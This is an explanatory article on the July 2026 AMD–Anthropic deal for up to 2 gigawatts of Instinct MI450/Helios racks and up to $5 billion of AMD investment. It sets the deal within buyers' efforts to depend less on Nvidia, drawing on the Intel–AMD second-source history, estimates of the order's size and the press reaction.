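# The AMD–Anthropic Deal of July 2026 and the Effort to Depend Less on Nvidia

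## What does it mean to depend on Nvidia, and what is a second source?

On 22 July 2026, the chip designer AMD and Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, announced that Anthropic would deploy up to 2 gigawatts of AMD's Instinct MI450 chips and that AMD would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. Nvidia sells most of the chips that train and run large AI models, and its biggest customers have spent years looking for other suppliers. Some have designed their own chips, and several have signed large contracts with AMD, Nvidia's main rival in graphics processors. Press coverage of these contracts often fails to distinguish between adding suppliers alongside Nvidia and replacing it. Telling the two apart requires knowing what a buyer gets from Nvidia and what it would take to get the same thing elsewhere.

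### Accelerators, racks and gigawatts

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and running it mostly means multiplying and adding them. An accelerator is a chip that does this arithmetic quickly. It can perform several thousand operations in parallel, according to a French government note for the OECD's *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025). This gives it far more computing power for this purpose than an ordinary computer's central processor. Graphics processing units (GPUs) are the most common kind of accelerator. Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium are custom chips, which are accelerators that a cloud or AI company designs for its own needs.

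To train a model, a developer feeds it enormous quantities of data and adjusts its parameters after each batch, so thousands of accelerators have to exchange results continually, often for weeks. The consultancy Copenhagen Economics (2025) describes pre-training, the building of a new model from scratch, as the industry's most computationally intensive workload. Inference runs the finished model to answer users. Each question needs far fewer chips and can be processed independently of the others, so an operator can spread inference over machines of different makes. Nvidia's rivals have therefore tended to start with inference. Goldman reported in *AMD stock jumps on OpenAI deal* (2025) that in October 2025 Nvidia still dominated training, while inference could use a wider range of chips.

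The largest models do not fit into the memory of one accelerator, so operators split them across many, and each chip loses time waiting for results from the others. To shorten the wait, makers now pack dozens of accelerators into one cabinet with processors, cooling and fast links, and sell the whole as a rack-scale system. A faster chip is no longer enough to win an order, because customers compare entire systems. Nvidia's 2026 generation, Vera Rubin, combines seven kinds of chip, and Nvidia's conference brochure presents the "pod", a group of racks, as the new unit of design. AMD's competing rack, Helios, uses its MI455X chip. Before the MI450 generation launched, the research firm SemiAnalysis thought that AMD could not fully catch up until it had its own rack in production, which the firm expected in the second half of 2026.

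Large orders are measured in gigawatts of electric power, and one gigawatt is roughly the output of a big nuclear reactor. The unit is practical because each data-centre site has a fixed amount of power. A developer secures the grid connection years ahead, often before anyone knows which chips will fill the building. But the gigawatt is a poor measure of computing. Nvidia's *Sustainability Report Fiscal Year 2026* treats chip and system design as the main factor in how much work each watt does, and the conference brochure quotes a CNBC line that Vera Rubin is ten times as efficient as its predecessor. That claim is advertising, but even if the true figure were a third of that, a gigawatt of this year's machines would be a very different purchase from a gigawatt of last year's, and the same goes for a gigawatt of AMD's machines and one of Nvidia's.

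### What it would cost to leave

The chips are the easiest part of Nvidia's system to replace, at least gradually. A buyer can run its Nvidia machines until they are out of date and place the next order elsewhere. The French authorities noted that research quickly makes accelerators obsolete. They counted this as a burden on owners, but it also means that buyers can choose a supplier again every few years. In a mixed fleet, however, work no longer moves freely between machines, and the operator needs two sets of spares and expertise.

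Software ties buyers to Nvidia more tightly. Developers mostly write models in frameworks such as PyTorch, which rely on lower-level software from the chip's maker. A speaker at an OECD discussion stressed that these lower layers are not interchangeable, because Nvidia's accelerators require CUDA and AMD's require ROCm. A buyer who leaves Nvidia can keep the code written in the framework but has to retune whatever its engineers wrote for CUDA, then check that the model still gives the same answers at an acceptable speed. The analysis firm TechInsights (2026) called this dependence a durable lock-in, but also described start-ups whose compilers (programs that translate code for a particular chip) should make switching cheaper. Much of the cost of switching is fixed, because moving one model to a new kind of chip takes similar effort whether the owner then runs it on five hundred chips or five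 hundred thousand. A company of Anthropic's size can therefore switch at a far lower cost per chip than a small one can.

Buyers also depend on Nvidia for networking, the part outsiders most often forget. NVLink, Nvidia's own connection, joins the GPUs inside a rack, while InfiniBand or Ethernet carries data between racks. Nvidia's data-centre networking revenue rose 142% in fiscal 2026, which ended in January, while its total revenue rose 65%. The Energy Mag attributed the networking surge chiefly to NVLink. A buyer who moves to AMD can keep using Ethernet, which many firms sell, but loses NVLink and has to change the rack along with the chips, because AMD's GPUs do not plug into NVLink.

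Nvidia's customers also face a delivery queue. In November 2026, new orders for its B300 chip faced waits of 26 to 40 weeks, and new orders for its GB300 racks 14 to 26 weeks, according to figures from Taiwan's *Commercial Times* that Faisal cited in *Nvidia B300 Orders Now Face Waits of Up to 40 Weeks* (2026). Existing orders were mostly on schedule. A customer that gave up its place and later changed its mind could lose half a year or more. The French authorities observed, however, that the largest technology companies negotiate preferential agreements and get chips even when others cannot.

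Customers may also worry about losing Nvidia's goodwill. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has always closely watched how the company divides its chips among cloud customers, according to The Information's *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia*. An older case against a different company, Intel, makes the worry reasonable. The US competition regulator, the FTC (2009), alleged that Intel guaranteed supply during shortages to some computer makers that bought all or nearly all their processors from it, and cut off supply to others that bought too much from rivals. A French antitrust inquiry into Nvidia centres on CUDA and Nvidia's investments rather than on how it rations chips, according to The Next Web's July 2026 report *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*.

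Buyers who stay with Nvidia pay high prices. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 75% for the quarter that ended in January 2026, so of every four dollars customers paid, three remained after the direct cost of production. A rival can charge much less and still make money. A buyer who switches gains the discount minus the cost of moving software and staff, which for a small buyer may well be a net loss. But price is also the only part of dependence that a second supplier can ease for a buyer who never leaves, because Nvidia only has to believe that the buyer could. The analyst Jack Gold told Goldman that OpenAI, which had just signed its own contract with AMD, would have much more leverage in negotiations with two suppliers than with one.

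### IBM, Intel and the original second source

A second source is a supplier that can deliver a usable substitute in volume, so that a buyer does not have to rely on one seller. The chip industry first used the term more narrowly. As the Supreme Court of California explained in *Advanced Micro Devices, Inc. v. Intel Corp.* (1994), a chip's developer would license another company to make and sell the chip for a royalty, because computer makers wanted competition and a reliable supply.

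The famous example of a second source is AMD itself. When IBM planned its personal computer at the start of the 1980s, Motorola's 68000 was the stronger processor, but Motorola was only beginning to ship samples. IBM wanted a cheap chip that was already in full production and had a second source, according to EEJournal, and it picked Intel's design. AMD's *Complaint*, which opened its 2005 lawsuit against Intel, says that IBM refused to rely on a single supplier and demanded that Intel license another manufacturer, and that AMD gave up its own competing architecture to become that manufacturer. AMD was not a neutral source, but Tom's Hardware also says that IBM forced Intel to accept a second source. The PC went on sale in August 1981, and Intel and AMD signed a ten-year exchange agreement in February 1982.

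The economists Farrell and Gallini (1988) showed in *Second-Sourcing as a Commitment* why a monopolist can profit from creating a competitor, as Intel agreed to do. Suppose a new chip is worth 100 to a computer maker, which must first spend 30 designing a machine around it. Once the computer maker has spent the 30, a sole seller can charge it up to 100, leaving it with a loss of 30. A computer maker that foresees this never adopts the chip. If a licensed rival will hold the later price to 60, the computer maker comes out 10 ahead and adopts the chip, and the original seller gets a share of the sales instead of none. The argument works only if setup costs are large and the computer maker believes the promise of a lower price.

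Intel broke its agreement with AMD. According to the court, which relied on an arbitrator's findings, Intel wanted from mid-1984 to be the only source of its next processor, the 386. It decided to take no more products from AMD, which was how AMD would have earned the right to make the new chip. Intel hid the decision because customers might have gone elsewhere. One manager noted in 1985 that Intel did not need a second source, "especially since everyone assumes AMD will be one." The 386 reached the market in July 1986. AMD had to reverse-engineer it and did not produce its own version until March 1991, a delay for which the arbitrator partly blamed AMD.

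AMD's alternative to Nvidia's chips is harder for customers to adopt than its alternative to Intel's was, but AMD is freer to compete with Nvidia. AMD's licensed 8086 was identical to Intel's, so every program ran on it unchanged. Its accelerators are its own design with their own software, so customers have to do work to adopt them. The Intel license, however, also constrained AMD. Justice Kennard, dissenting in the California case, pointed out that royalties and an identical product would both have limited how hard AMD could compete with Intel's 386. Nvidia also cannot end AMD's role by withholding the next design, as Intel did.

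### Four tests

Whether a company has become a second source in the sense that matters to buyers comes down to four questions.

1. *Does the substitute run the same work?* For accelerators this means the same models, at comparable speed and reliability, after an amount of porting that the customer will put up with. A chip may pass for inference and fail for training.
2. *Does it arrive in volume?* Contracts for "up to" so many gigawatts set a ceiling. Only machines in operation relieve a shortage, and a substitute that comes five years late, like AMD's 386, leaves customers dependent for those five years.
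3. *Do buyers choose it without special inducements?* A low price is simply how a newcomer competes. It is harder to read a sale in which the seller also invests in the customer, guarantees its debts or gives it shares. AMD granted OpenAI a warrant, a right to buy shares at a set price, that could bring it up to 10% of AMD as it deployed the chips. SemiAnalysis had earlier reported that interest from OpenAI and a few other major customers depended on "sweet-heart pricing". Nvidia invests in its customers too, so a fair comparison has to count the inducements on both sides.
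4. *Does it change the first supplier's prices or sales?* Here the Intel precedent is discouraging. Figures in AMD's complaint put its share of processors of the PC type at 7.3% of units in 1997 and 15.8% in 2004, with a peak of 20.2% in 2001. Intel stayed near or above 80% throughout. AMD blamed coercion of customers by Intel, and whatever the cause, a second source had existed for two decades without ending the first supplier's dominance.

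### Adding a supplier and replacing one

In a shortage, a new supplier can pass the first two tests without reducing Nvidia's sales. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in August 2026 that customers' forecasts pointed to sales doubling next year, but that limited supply would hold growth to about 70%, as Martin reported in *What Nvidia's Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania* (2026). Analysts expected revenue of about $411 billion for the current fiscal year. Doubling that would give $822 billion and 70% growth would give $699 billion, so Nvidia would be unable to meet about $123 billion of demand.

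For every 100 racks that customers want, Nvidia can deliver 85. If AMD delivers another 10, Nvidia still sells 85, but its share of the racks delivered falls from 100% to 89%. If demand then falls to 90 racks and customers keep their 10 from AMD, Nvidia sells only 80, and AMD's racks have begun to replace Nvidia's under the same AMD contract. This is why a falling market share is weak evidence of replacement as long as the shortage lasts, and why Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, could plausibly describe his company's AMD contract as "all incremental to our work with Nvidia".

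Customers' forecasts are not firm orders, and customers who expect rationing have reason to ask for more than they need, so the true gap may be smaller than Kress's figures imply. AMD's racks also do not all add to the total supply. The tightest constraint Nvidia reported was memory chips, and both companies have to buy those from the same three big manufacturers. Fortune (2026) put Nvidia's supply-related commitments, which reserve components and factory capacity in advance, above $50 billion by February 2026. If AMD secures memory that Nvidia would otherwise have bought, an extra AMD rack means one fewer from Nvidia, even during a shortage. The total grows if AMD's orders lead the memory makers to expand or use capacity that Nvidia could not have used.

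## What did AMD and Anthropic agree?

AMD and Anthropic announced a deal for up to 2 gigawatts of chips and an AMD investment of up to $5 billion, with no minimum for either. In the press release, AMD wrote that deployment of the first gigawatt would begin in the first half of 2027 and that its investment would come "in the future". The companies gave no price and no date for the second gigawatt. Later filings explained how the investment works, but much less is public about the chip order.

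### The terms

Anthropic will install Helios racks, and AMD designs most of the main chips inside them. AMD's "Venice" server processors run the ordinary programs around the model and supply data to the company's MI455X GPUs. AMD's Pensando chips manage the network. Their jobs include balancing load and encrypting traffic, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026). The racks use AMD's ROCm software. AMD earns more from a full rack than from GPUs alone, and Anthropic has to rely on AMD's networking and software as well as its chips.

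Anthropic was already using the MI355X, an earlier AMD GPU, so its engineers had some experience with ROCm before the deal. The companies did not reveal how many of these chips Anthropic had or what it ran on them. Tom Brown, Anthropic's co-founder and chief compute officer, said the new capacity would be used for both training and serving Claude, but did not say in what proportion. He added that a varied fleet "lets us map the right workloads to the right hardware."

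The two companies also began a multiyear engineering project in which their teams will use Claude to tune programs for AMD's GPUs and to speed up work on ROCm. If Claude makes it cheaper to rewrite and test low-level code, Anthropic's move to AMD's GPUs will cost less. Improvements to ROCm would help AMD's other customers too. AMD will also "broadly adopt" Claude among its engineers, which makes it a customer of Anthropic.

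| Term | What the companies announced | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Up to 2 gigawatts | Minimum order, price |
| Timing | First gigawatt begins in the first half of 2027 | Completion date, any date for the second gigawatt |
| Investment | Up to $5 billion from AMD | Conditions, dates, price per share |
| Joint software work | Multiyear, on ROCm and AMD GPUs | Targets, exact length |
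| Claude at AMD | Broad use in engineering and product development | Number of users, fees |

AMD used the word "committed" only for its own investment. The companies wrote that Anthropic would deploy the chips. AMD's legal notice lists the capacity, timing and investment as forward-looking statements, meaning that actual results may differ. Such notices are routine for American companies.

Judging by AMD's accounts, its "up to" agreements most likely set out a plan, and customers place firm orders later for shorter periods. By June 2026 AMD already had multiyear agreements with OpenAI and Meta for up to 6 gigawatts each. Yet AMD's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its report to the US securities regulator for the quarter that ended on 27 June, lists only $222 million of revenue still to come under contracts of more than a year. A binding order for even a tenth of a gigawatt would probably have been worth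 more than that. Anthropic signed after the quarter closed and its contract may be stricter, but nothing in the announcement indicates this.

### From gigawatts to racks and dollars

The Wall Street Journal valued the deal at tens of billions of dollars. A rough calculation shows where a figure of that size comes from. It uses AMD's figure for the number of GPUs per rack and assumes the other inputs.

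1. *Power.* Assume that the 2 gigawatts cover everything on the site and that cooling and electrical losses take a fifth. That leaves 1.6 gigawatts for the racks.
2. *Racks.* Assume that a Helios rack draws 200 kilowatts, or roughly 2 kilowatts per GPU plus an allowance for everything else in the cabinet. Then 1.6 gigawatts can run 8,000 racks.
3. *GPUs.* Each rack holds 72 GPUs, as SiliconANGLE reported, so 8,000 racks hold 576,000.
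4. *Dollars.* Assume a price of $4 million per rack. The full 2 gigawatts then cost $32 billion, or $16 billion per gigawatt.

The total depends heavily on these guesses. If a rack draws 250 kilowatts and costs $3 million, Anthropic would need 6,400 racks and pay about $19 billion. If the 2 gigawatts count only the power that reaches the racks, and each rack costs $5 million, Anthropic would need 10,000 racks and pay $50 billion. Neither total includes buildings or grid connections. The Journal's description fits nearly all of this range, so it confirms little more than the order of magnitude.

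An order of $32 billion would be very large for AMD, whose whole data-centre division had sales of $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026. It would be a modest part of Anthropic's plans. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, took the $567 billion figure from the share-listing documents Anthropic filed in October. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported $895.4 billion of compute commitments from an amended filing. The AMD hardware would be about 4% to 6% of these totals.

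### Who will own the racks?

Anthropic may not own all of this equipment. The Journal reported that Anthropic would buy some of the chips and lease others through cloud companies. The announcement used the word "deploy", which covers both buying and leasing, although some news reports said Anthropic would "purchase" the full amount.

Leasing would fit how Anthropic usually gets its computing. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that the company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. By 30 June, three weeks before the AMD announcement, it had also signed leases worth about $321.4 billion that had not yet started. At the assumed price of $4 million each, $482 million would buy about 120 Helios racks, and the first gigawatt alone needs about 4,000. Buying even half of that gigawatt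 outright would require far more than Anthropic had ever spent on equipment. That is possible, since Forlini also reported that Anthropic planned to set up its own data centres.

The split between buying and leasing also means that adding up AMD's announced deals could count some racks twice. When a cloud company buys Helios racks from AMD and rents them to Anthropic, the same racks could appear in both the cloud company's announced order and Anthropic's 2 gigawatts.

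The sites were also undecided. *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute*, an article the education company DeepLearning.AI published soon after the announcement, described the data centres as "as-yet-undetermined". It also said the companies planned to have the hardware running in 2027, but they had promised only to start the first gigawatt that year.

### Did AMD agree to a backstop?

The Journal also reported that AMD and Anthropic were discussing a backstop for future data-centre leases, in which AMD would promise to cover payments Anthropic could not make. *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute* summarised the plan as AMD guaranteeing some of the construction debt.

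A developer usually pays for building a data centre by borrowing against the rent its tenant has promised to pay for many years. If a lender doubts that a young AI company will still be paying in ten years, it charges more interest or refuses the loan. If AMD guarantees the rent, the lender can rely on AMD's credit as well. Cutting the interest rate on a $10 billion loan by one percentage point saves $100 million a year.

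AMD would have to pay under the guarantee only if Anthropic failed to pay. That would be most likely in a general slump in AI, when AMD's chip sales would be falling too, so AMD could lose a large customer and have to pay that customer's rent in the same year.

No backstop agreement had become public by early December 2026, though several items in AMD's quarterly report could be mistaken for one. As of 27 June, AMD had guaranteed data-centre leases for other companies, and those guarantees could cost it up to $4.1 billion. It gave them before the Anthropic announcement and did not name the tenants. After 27 June, AMD signed data-centre leases of its own, with payments of $9.5 billion over terms of up to 16 years. These leases start in 2027 and 2028, when Anthropic's racks are also expected to be installed, but AMD did not disclose whose machines the buildings would hold. Its summary of commitments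 made since the quarter ended lists these leases and an investment of up to $5 billion, but no new guarantee.

AMD could have agreed to a guarantee later. In *Anthropic After the IPO*, an article based largely on Anthropic's final prospectus, Zinner (2026) noted that suppliers' contracts with Anthropic set out what happens if rent goes unpaid, but did not link that term to AMD.

### AMD's investment and its stake

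In the same quarterly report, AMD described investment commitments of up to $5 billion as "subject to certain conditions" and said it expected to make the investments through its 2028 fiscal year, which ends in December 2028. AMD did not name Anthropic in that passage, but the amount and timing match the deal. The prospectus confirmed the Journal's report that AMD would invest as Anthropic deployed the chips. According to Zinner, AMD had agreed to buy shares as the delivery and deployment of its chips reached specified milestones.

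Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November 2026 and sold another $26 billion of shares privately to seven technology companies. AMD bought about $2.5 billion of them when the private sale closed on 20 November. This was an early payment of half the maximum AMD had pledged in July and did not raise that maximum, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists About $2.5 Billion AMD Stock Purchase* (2026) had pointed out before the sale.

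According to the prospectus, the early payment counts against the pledge "on a dollar-for-dollar basis". Suppose, for illustration, that each half gigawatt Anthropic deployed would have released $1.25 billion from AMD. After the November purchase, the first two half gigawatts would release no new money, because AMD has already paid for them, and the third and fourth would release $1.25 billion each. The companies have not published the real milestones, but the effect is the same whatever they are. Anthropic received the first $2.5 billion without having to deploy any Helios racks, and only the remaining $2.5 billion depends on deploying them.

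AMD's stake is small and gives it no say in how Anthropic is run. In July, Asharq Al-Awsat's *AMD Says Will Invest up to $5 Bn in Anthropic* reported an estimated valuation of $965 billion for Anthropic. At that valuation, $5 billion would buy about 0.5% of the company, and the $2.5 billion already paid would buy about 0.26%. AMD received Class N shares, which, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), have no voting rights except where the law requires them. Their holders are mainly strategic business partners, and the shares generally convert to ordinary voting stock when sold to an unaffiliated buyer. Any influence AMD has over Anthropic's choice of chips must therefore come from its contracts and products. Nvidia, Google, Broadcom, Microsoft, Micron and an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC also bought shares in the same private sale.

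AMD's investment is an inducement for Anthropic to buy its hardware, but a weaker one than the $5 billion figure suggests. If AMD had simply given Anthropic the money, this would amount to a discount of about 16% on the $32 billion hardware price estimated above. But AMD gets shares in return, so it gives something away only to the extent that it overpays for them. If it invested the full $5 billion and the shares then lost half their value, it would lose $2.5 billion, or about 8% of the hardware's price. AMD announced no warrant for Anthropic like those it granted OpenAI and Meta.

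By November, Anthropic also expected to keep about $117 billion from its public and private share sales, according to Zinner, so AMD's payment was about 2% of the total. The payment may have mattered more in July, when Anthropic could not yet be sure that its listing would succeed.

AMD had enough cash to invest in Anthropic without borrowing. It held $13.1 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. In August it raised another $4.75 billion, close to the amount it had pledged to Anthropic, in its largest dollar bond sale. *AMD raises $4.75bn in its biggest ever bond sale* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the sale came weeks after the pledge.

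### Progress by December 2026

In its second-quarter results, AMD (2026) announced that it had launched its Helios racks and named Anthropic among the companies deploying them, along with OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and several smaller cloud providers. Anthropic's own start date was still months away, so its inclusion does not mean that it already had racks running.

In November, EconoTimes still gave the first half of 2027 as the start date for the first gigawatt, but it was repeating the July terms and had no news from a construction site.

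Anthropic could have used the capacity sooner. Rijo reported that in the third quarter of 2026 the company spent $5 billion on short-term computing and had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17.0 billion, after an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before. Even if AMD delivers on time, Anthropic will have to rely on other suppliers until 2027.

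## How did the press read the deal in July 2026?

Most reporters and analysts treated the deal as a success for AMD and a source of badly needed computing capacity for Anthropic. Some also saw it as another case of a chipmaker paying its own customer. Reporters usually described Nvidia as the leader that AMD was trying to catch, and they did not describe Anthropic as giving up Nvidia's chips. The day's strongest language about Nvidia was a headline about a "rebellion", but that article was about other companies.

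### Rumours before the announcement

By mid-June 2026 there was a rumour that AMD had secured Anthropic as another very large customer for the MI450. Mujtaba reported it in *AMD's Instinct MI450 Reportedly Secures A Major AI Customer*, an article for the hardware site Wccftech, citing only "recent chatter". AMD had hinted that it had several customers on OpenAI's scale, which made the rumour plausible but did not confirm that Anthropic was one of them. Mujtaba thought a chip shortage was pushing Anthropic towards AMD. Anthropic already used Nvidia's GPUs and Amazon's Trainium and had recently signed for several gigawatts of Google's TPUs, so on this account AMD was another potential source of capacity.

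Better evidence came on Monday 20 July, when SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, posted on X that Anthropic would buy AMD's chips. The firm inferred this from code that AMD's senior director of AI business had put on GitHub, a public site where programmers share their work. Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic Reportedly Testing AMD GPUs* (2026) reported the finding the same day and judged it fairly credible because of who had published the code.

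Code can show that engineers are preparing software for a particular customer, but it does not normally include the size of an order or prove that the customer has placed one. Two days later, AMD disclosed that Anthropic already used its older MI355X, so the code may have come from that work. SemiAnalysis was still right about the coming deal and named the customer before either company did.

Wallstreetcn's explanation of Anthropic's motives was less well supported. It wrote that Anthropic wanted to overcome supply risks and Nvidia's "monopolistic bargaining power", but quoted nobody from Anthropic. Its list of Anthropic's existing suppliers left out Amazon and included Samsung, which is best known for memory chips and for manufacturing other companies' designs.

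By Wednesday the news was partly expected. Morningstar's investment research note *AMD* (2026) said the deal "had been rumored in recent days". AMD was also opening its annual AI conference that day, so many technology reporters were already writing about the company when the Wall Street Journal broke the story.

### A success for AMD

Lilly (2026), in *AMD And Anthropic Strike Huge 2-Gigawatt MI450 Chip Deal* on HotHardware, called the agreement "another vote of confidence in AMD's AI hardware", citing Meta's February contract with AMD and Anthropic's earlier use of the MI355X. Anthropic's earlier use is the more persuasive evidence, because a customer that had already worked with AMD's chips and software was coming back for far more. But Anthropic was ordering a new chip in a new kind of rack, and it could learn only a little from the MI355X about how well thousands of Helios racks would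 run.

Jacob Bourne, an analyst at the research firm Emarketer, was more measured. In the Reuters report *AMD to sell Anthropic tens of billions in AI servers* (2026), he said that each such win "deepens AMD's credibility as the number-two to Nvidia" and supports "slow, steady share gains". His view is close to the idea of a second source. The quotation included no figures for either company's share.

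Morningstar gave the most detailed assessment. It called the deal "a clear net positive" and was pleased that AMD would have a third leading AI customer, after OpenAI and Meta. But it kept its fair value estimate for AMD at $450 a share because the deal fitted its existing forecast for chip and rack sales. AMD closed that day at $552.33, about 23% above the estimate. Analysts who had already assumed AMD would find more large customers now knew who one of them was, but had no reason to expect higher total sales.

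Morningstar also suspected that the Anthropic deal overlapped with one that AMD and Microsoft had announced on 20 July. Anthropic and OpenAI both rent computing from Microsoft's Azure cloud, so investors who added the announcements together might count some racks twice. This concern was missing from more enthusiastic coverage such as Barchart's *What a Major Anthropic Chip Deal Really Means for AMD Stock* (2026), which on 26 July called the deal "another important milestone" in AMD's growth.

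### Relief for Anthropic's shortage

Other reporters started from Anthropic's need for computing capacity. CNBC's *AMD to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic* listed the agreement among several deals Anthropic had announced that year to increase its capacity. An early Reuters story (2026) described Anthropic as racing to secure capacity while other developers sought to diversify beyond Nvidia.

The fuller Reuters report supported this with two examples. In May, Anthropic had agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia processors and 300 megawatts of capacity. In the week before the AMD announcement, a source had told Reuters that Meta was in talks to lease up to $10 billion of computing power to Anthropic over two years. Tom Brown, Anthropic's compute chief, gave the same explanation when the AMD deal was announced, saying that Anthropic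 needed computing power to keep Claude among the leading models and to serve its customers.

This reading has the best evidence behind it, because it fits both what Brown said and what Anthropic did. The early Reuters story put two motives side by side, getting more chips and depending less on Nvidia. Two months before the AMD announcement, Anthropic had rented a very large block of Nvidia chips. A company that mainly wanted to get away from Nvidia would have turned them down if it had a reasonable alternative. Renting them makes sense for a company that is short of capacity and takes whatever it can get soon. Anthropic may also have wanted a wider range of suppliers, but only the need for more chips explains both deals.

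But the AMD deal could not ease the shortage in July. At its full 2 gigawatts, it would supply more than six times the power of Colossus 1, but the first racks were not due until 2027. Quartz (2026) quoted Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, as saying that customers have to plan such purchases one to two years ahead. Anthropic was ordering for the demand it expected in 2027 and 2028. If its growth slows before then, the racks will arrive after the shortage that reporters used to explain the deal has ended.

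### Suppliers paying their customers

The same Reuters report called the agreement the "latest so-called circular deal", where a chipmaker invests in an AI company that is also one of its biggest customers. According to The Decoder, a German AI news site, critics object that chip and cloud companies give money to AI developers, which spend it on those companies' products, and that it is unclear whether the developers could ever pay these bills themselves.

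Circular financing can mislead investors by making sales look like evidence of demand when no outside money has come in. Suppose a chipmaker invests $5 billion in a customer, and the customer spends it all on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker reports $5 billion of sales, but it now holds shares in the customer instead of the cash. If those shares turn out to be worthless, it has given the products away.

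AMD's $5 billion would cover less than a sixth of the hardware's estimated price, and Anthropic would have to get the rest from customers, lenders or other investors. The second half of the critics' objection is therefore the more serious one, because the deal depends much more on whether people will pay enough for Claude than on AMD's money.

Morningstar thought AMD had negotiated better terms than in its first two large deals, in which it offered customers warrants. Meta, for example, could receive up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each, as Fortune (2026) reported in February. If Meta met every condition, those shares would be worth about $88 billion at AMD's closing price on 22 July, and they would dilute the holdings of AMD's other shareholders. In the Anthropic deal, AMD put up cash and was to receive valuable shares in return. A circular deal can therefore suggest that the supplier's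 bargaining position has improved, if its earlier deals were more generous to customers.

Critics had less evidence of the other form of support, AMD's possible guarantee of Anthropic's data-centre leases. Quartz noted that the Journal's report of those talks cited a single source. The objection to supplier financing also applies to Nvidia, which Reuters said had been in talks to invest $30 billion in OpenAI, six times the most AMD offered Anthropic. Such financing may well inflate demand for AI chips in general, but it does not show that AMD alone has to pay to win customers.

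### A challenge to Nvidia

Many articles presented the deal as part of a contest with Nvidia. Asharq Al-Awsat saw it as a sign of AMD's ambition to become a competitor in high-performance AI chips. Constellation Research wrote in *Anthropic to deploy AMD Helios in strategic pact* (2026) that Helios "goes head to head with Nvidia's integrated AI systems". Both are fair descriptions of what AMD was selling, but neither source offered evidence that Nvidia had lost an order. The Decoder described an effort by AMD to establish itself "alongside Nvidia", and Su, in a statement quoted by Lilly, expressed only the hope that the partnership would "establish Helios as a major platform".

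Commentary at the end of the week was cooler still. In SiliconANGLE's *AMD takes on Nvidia, US takes on Chinese AI models* (2026), published on 24 July, Robert Hof conceded that Nvidia might not win the whole AI market, given the new processors AMD had presented at its conference. He thought Nvidia might have to watch its rivals more closely but was "still the king, and looks stronger than ever". This columnist's judgement had little data behind it, but it shows that a writer could take AMD's progress seriously that week and still see no decline at Nvidia.

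### The "rebellion" headline

On the same Wednesday, the Israeli business daily Globes published a much more dramatic account, *The Tech Giants Take the Rebellion Against Nvidia to the Next Stage* (Trabelsi, 2026, in Hebrew). It described a race among large technology companies that had shifted resources into hardware. A reader could easily take the headline for a response to the Anthropic deal because of its date.

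The summary under the headline gives two other examples. Google had unveiled a chip that week to make its Gemini models more efficient, and AMD had expanded its work with Microsoft in competition with Nvidia's systems. Neither the headline nor the summary mentions Anthropic.

The timing also counts against any link:

| Event on 22 July | UTC | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Globes publishes the article | 11:23 | 7:23 a.m. |
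| Globes last changes it | 11:35 | 7:35 a.m. |
| A social-media post relays the Journal's report of the deal | about 12:34 | about 8:34 a.m. |
| HotHardware writes that the companies have "just announced" the deal | 15:11 | 11:11 a.m. |

Reuters credited the Journal with breaking the news. The Journal's story may have appeared somewhat earlier than the post that relayed it, so timing alone does not establish whether the headline was about the Anthropic deal. Trabelsi could also have known of the rumour about Anthropic, which was more than a month old. But the examples in the standfirst make it clear enough that the headline described a wider trend among large technology companies, so quoting it as a verdict on the deal would be misleading.

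### Were the buyers rebelling?

The buyers described something much milder than the turn against Nvidia that the word "rebellion" suggests. When AMD (2026) announced the Microsoft agreement on 20 July, it called the deal an expansion of a "long-term strategic partnership" and said Microsoft would use Helios to run advanced models for itself and its cloud customers. Brown spoke of "securing the capacity we need" in a statement carried by Quartz. Altman had already called OpenAI's AMD contract an addition to its work with Nvidia. According to Fortune, Meta announced a long-term partnership with Nvidia for millions of chips only days before it signed with AMD in February.

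These statements deserve some scepticism. Companies that need Nvidia's chips and worry about their place in its delivery queue have good reason to be polite about Nvidia in public. A buyer that planned to leave Nvidia in three years would probably issue the same press release as one that planned to stay.

Their purchases are stronger evidence that they still needed Nvidia. Meta's Nvidia partnership and Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1 both committed large sums to computing on Nvidia's chips within months of an AMD contract. But the purchases are weak evidence about the long run, because during a shortage a company that hopes to leave Nvidia must keep using its chips until it has enough other chips.

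Trabelsi's word fits Google best. Google designs its own accelerators, and when it runs Gemini on one, it doesn't need an Nvidia chip for that work. Microsoft and Anthropic were adding an outside supplier whose products they could run alongside Nvidia's. The headline grouped Google with them, though only Google's approach routinely takes work away from Nvidia's chips.

The full headline in Globes also opened with a quotation, "They want a cheaper model". By that account, the giants wanted lower prices, which doesn't require leaving Nvidia. A buyer that can credibly threaten to order from AMD may get a discount from Nvidia and then spend the savings on more Nvidia chips. "Bargaining" would describe this behavior better than "rebellion".

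### What the share prices can show

AMD's shares rose on the day of the announcement, but Nvidia's rose more. The figures below are changes from the previous day's close, taken from Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026) and its midday edition.

| 22 July | 1:05 p.m. in New York | Close |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | +2.17% | +1.45% |
| Nvidia | +3.26% | +2.29% |
| PHLX Semiconductor Index | +1.2% | +0.4% |

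Broadcom, which works with Google on its TPUs, gained 2.7%, as Couto (2026) reported in *US Stocks Close Lower Ahead of Big Tech Earnings*. So shares in three companies that compete for the same AI budgets rose on the day one of them announced a large contract.

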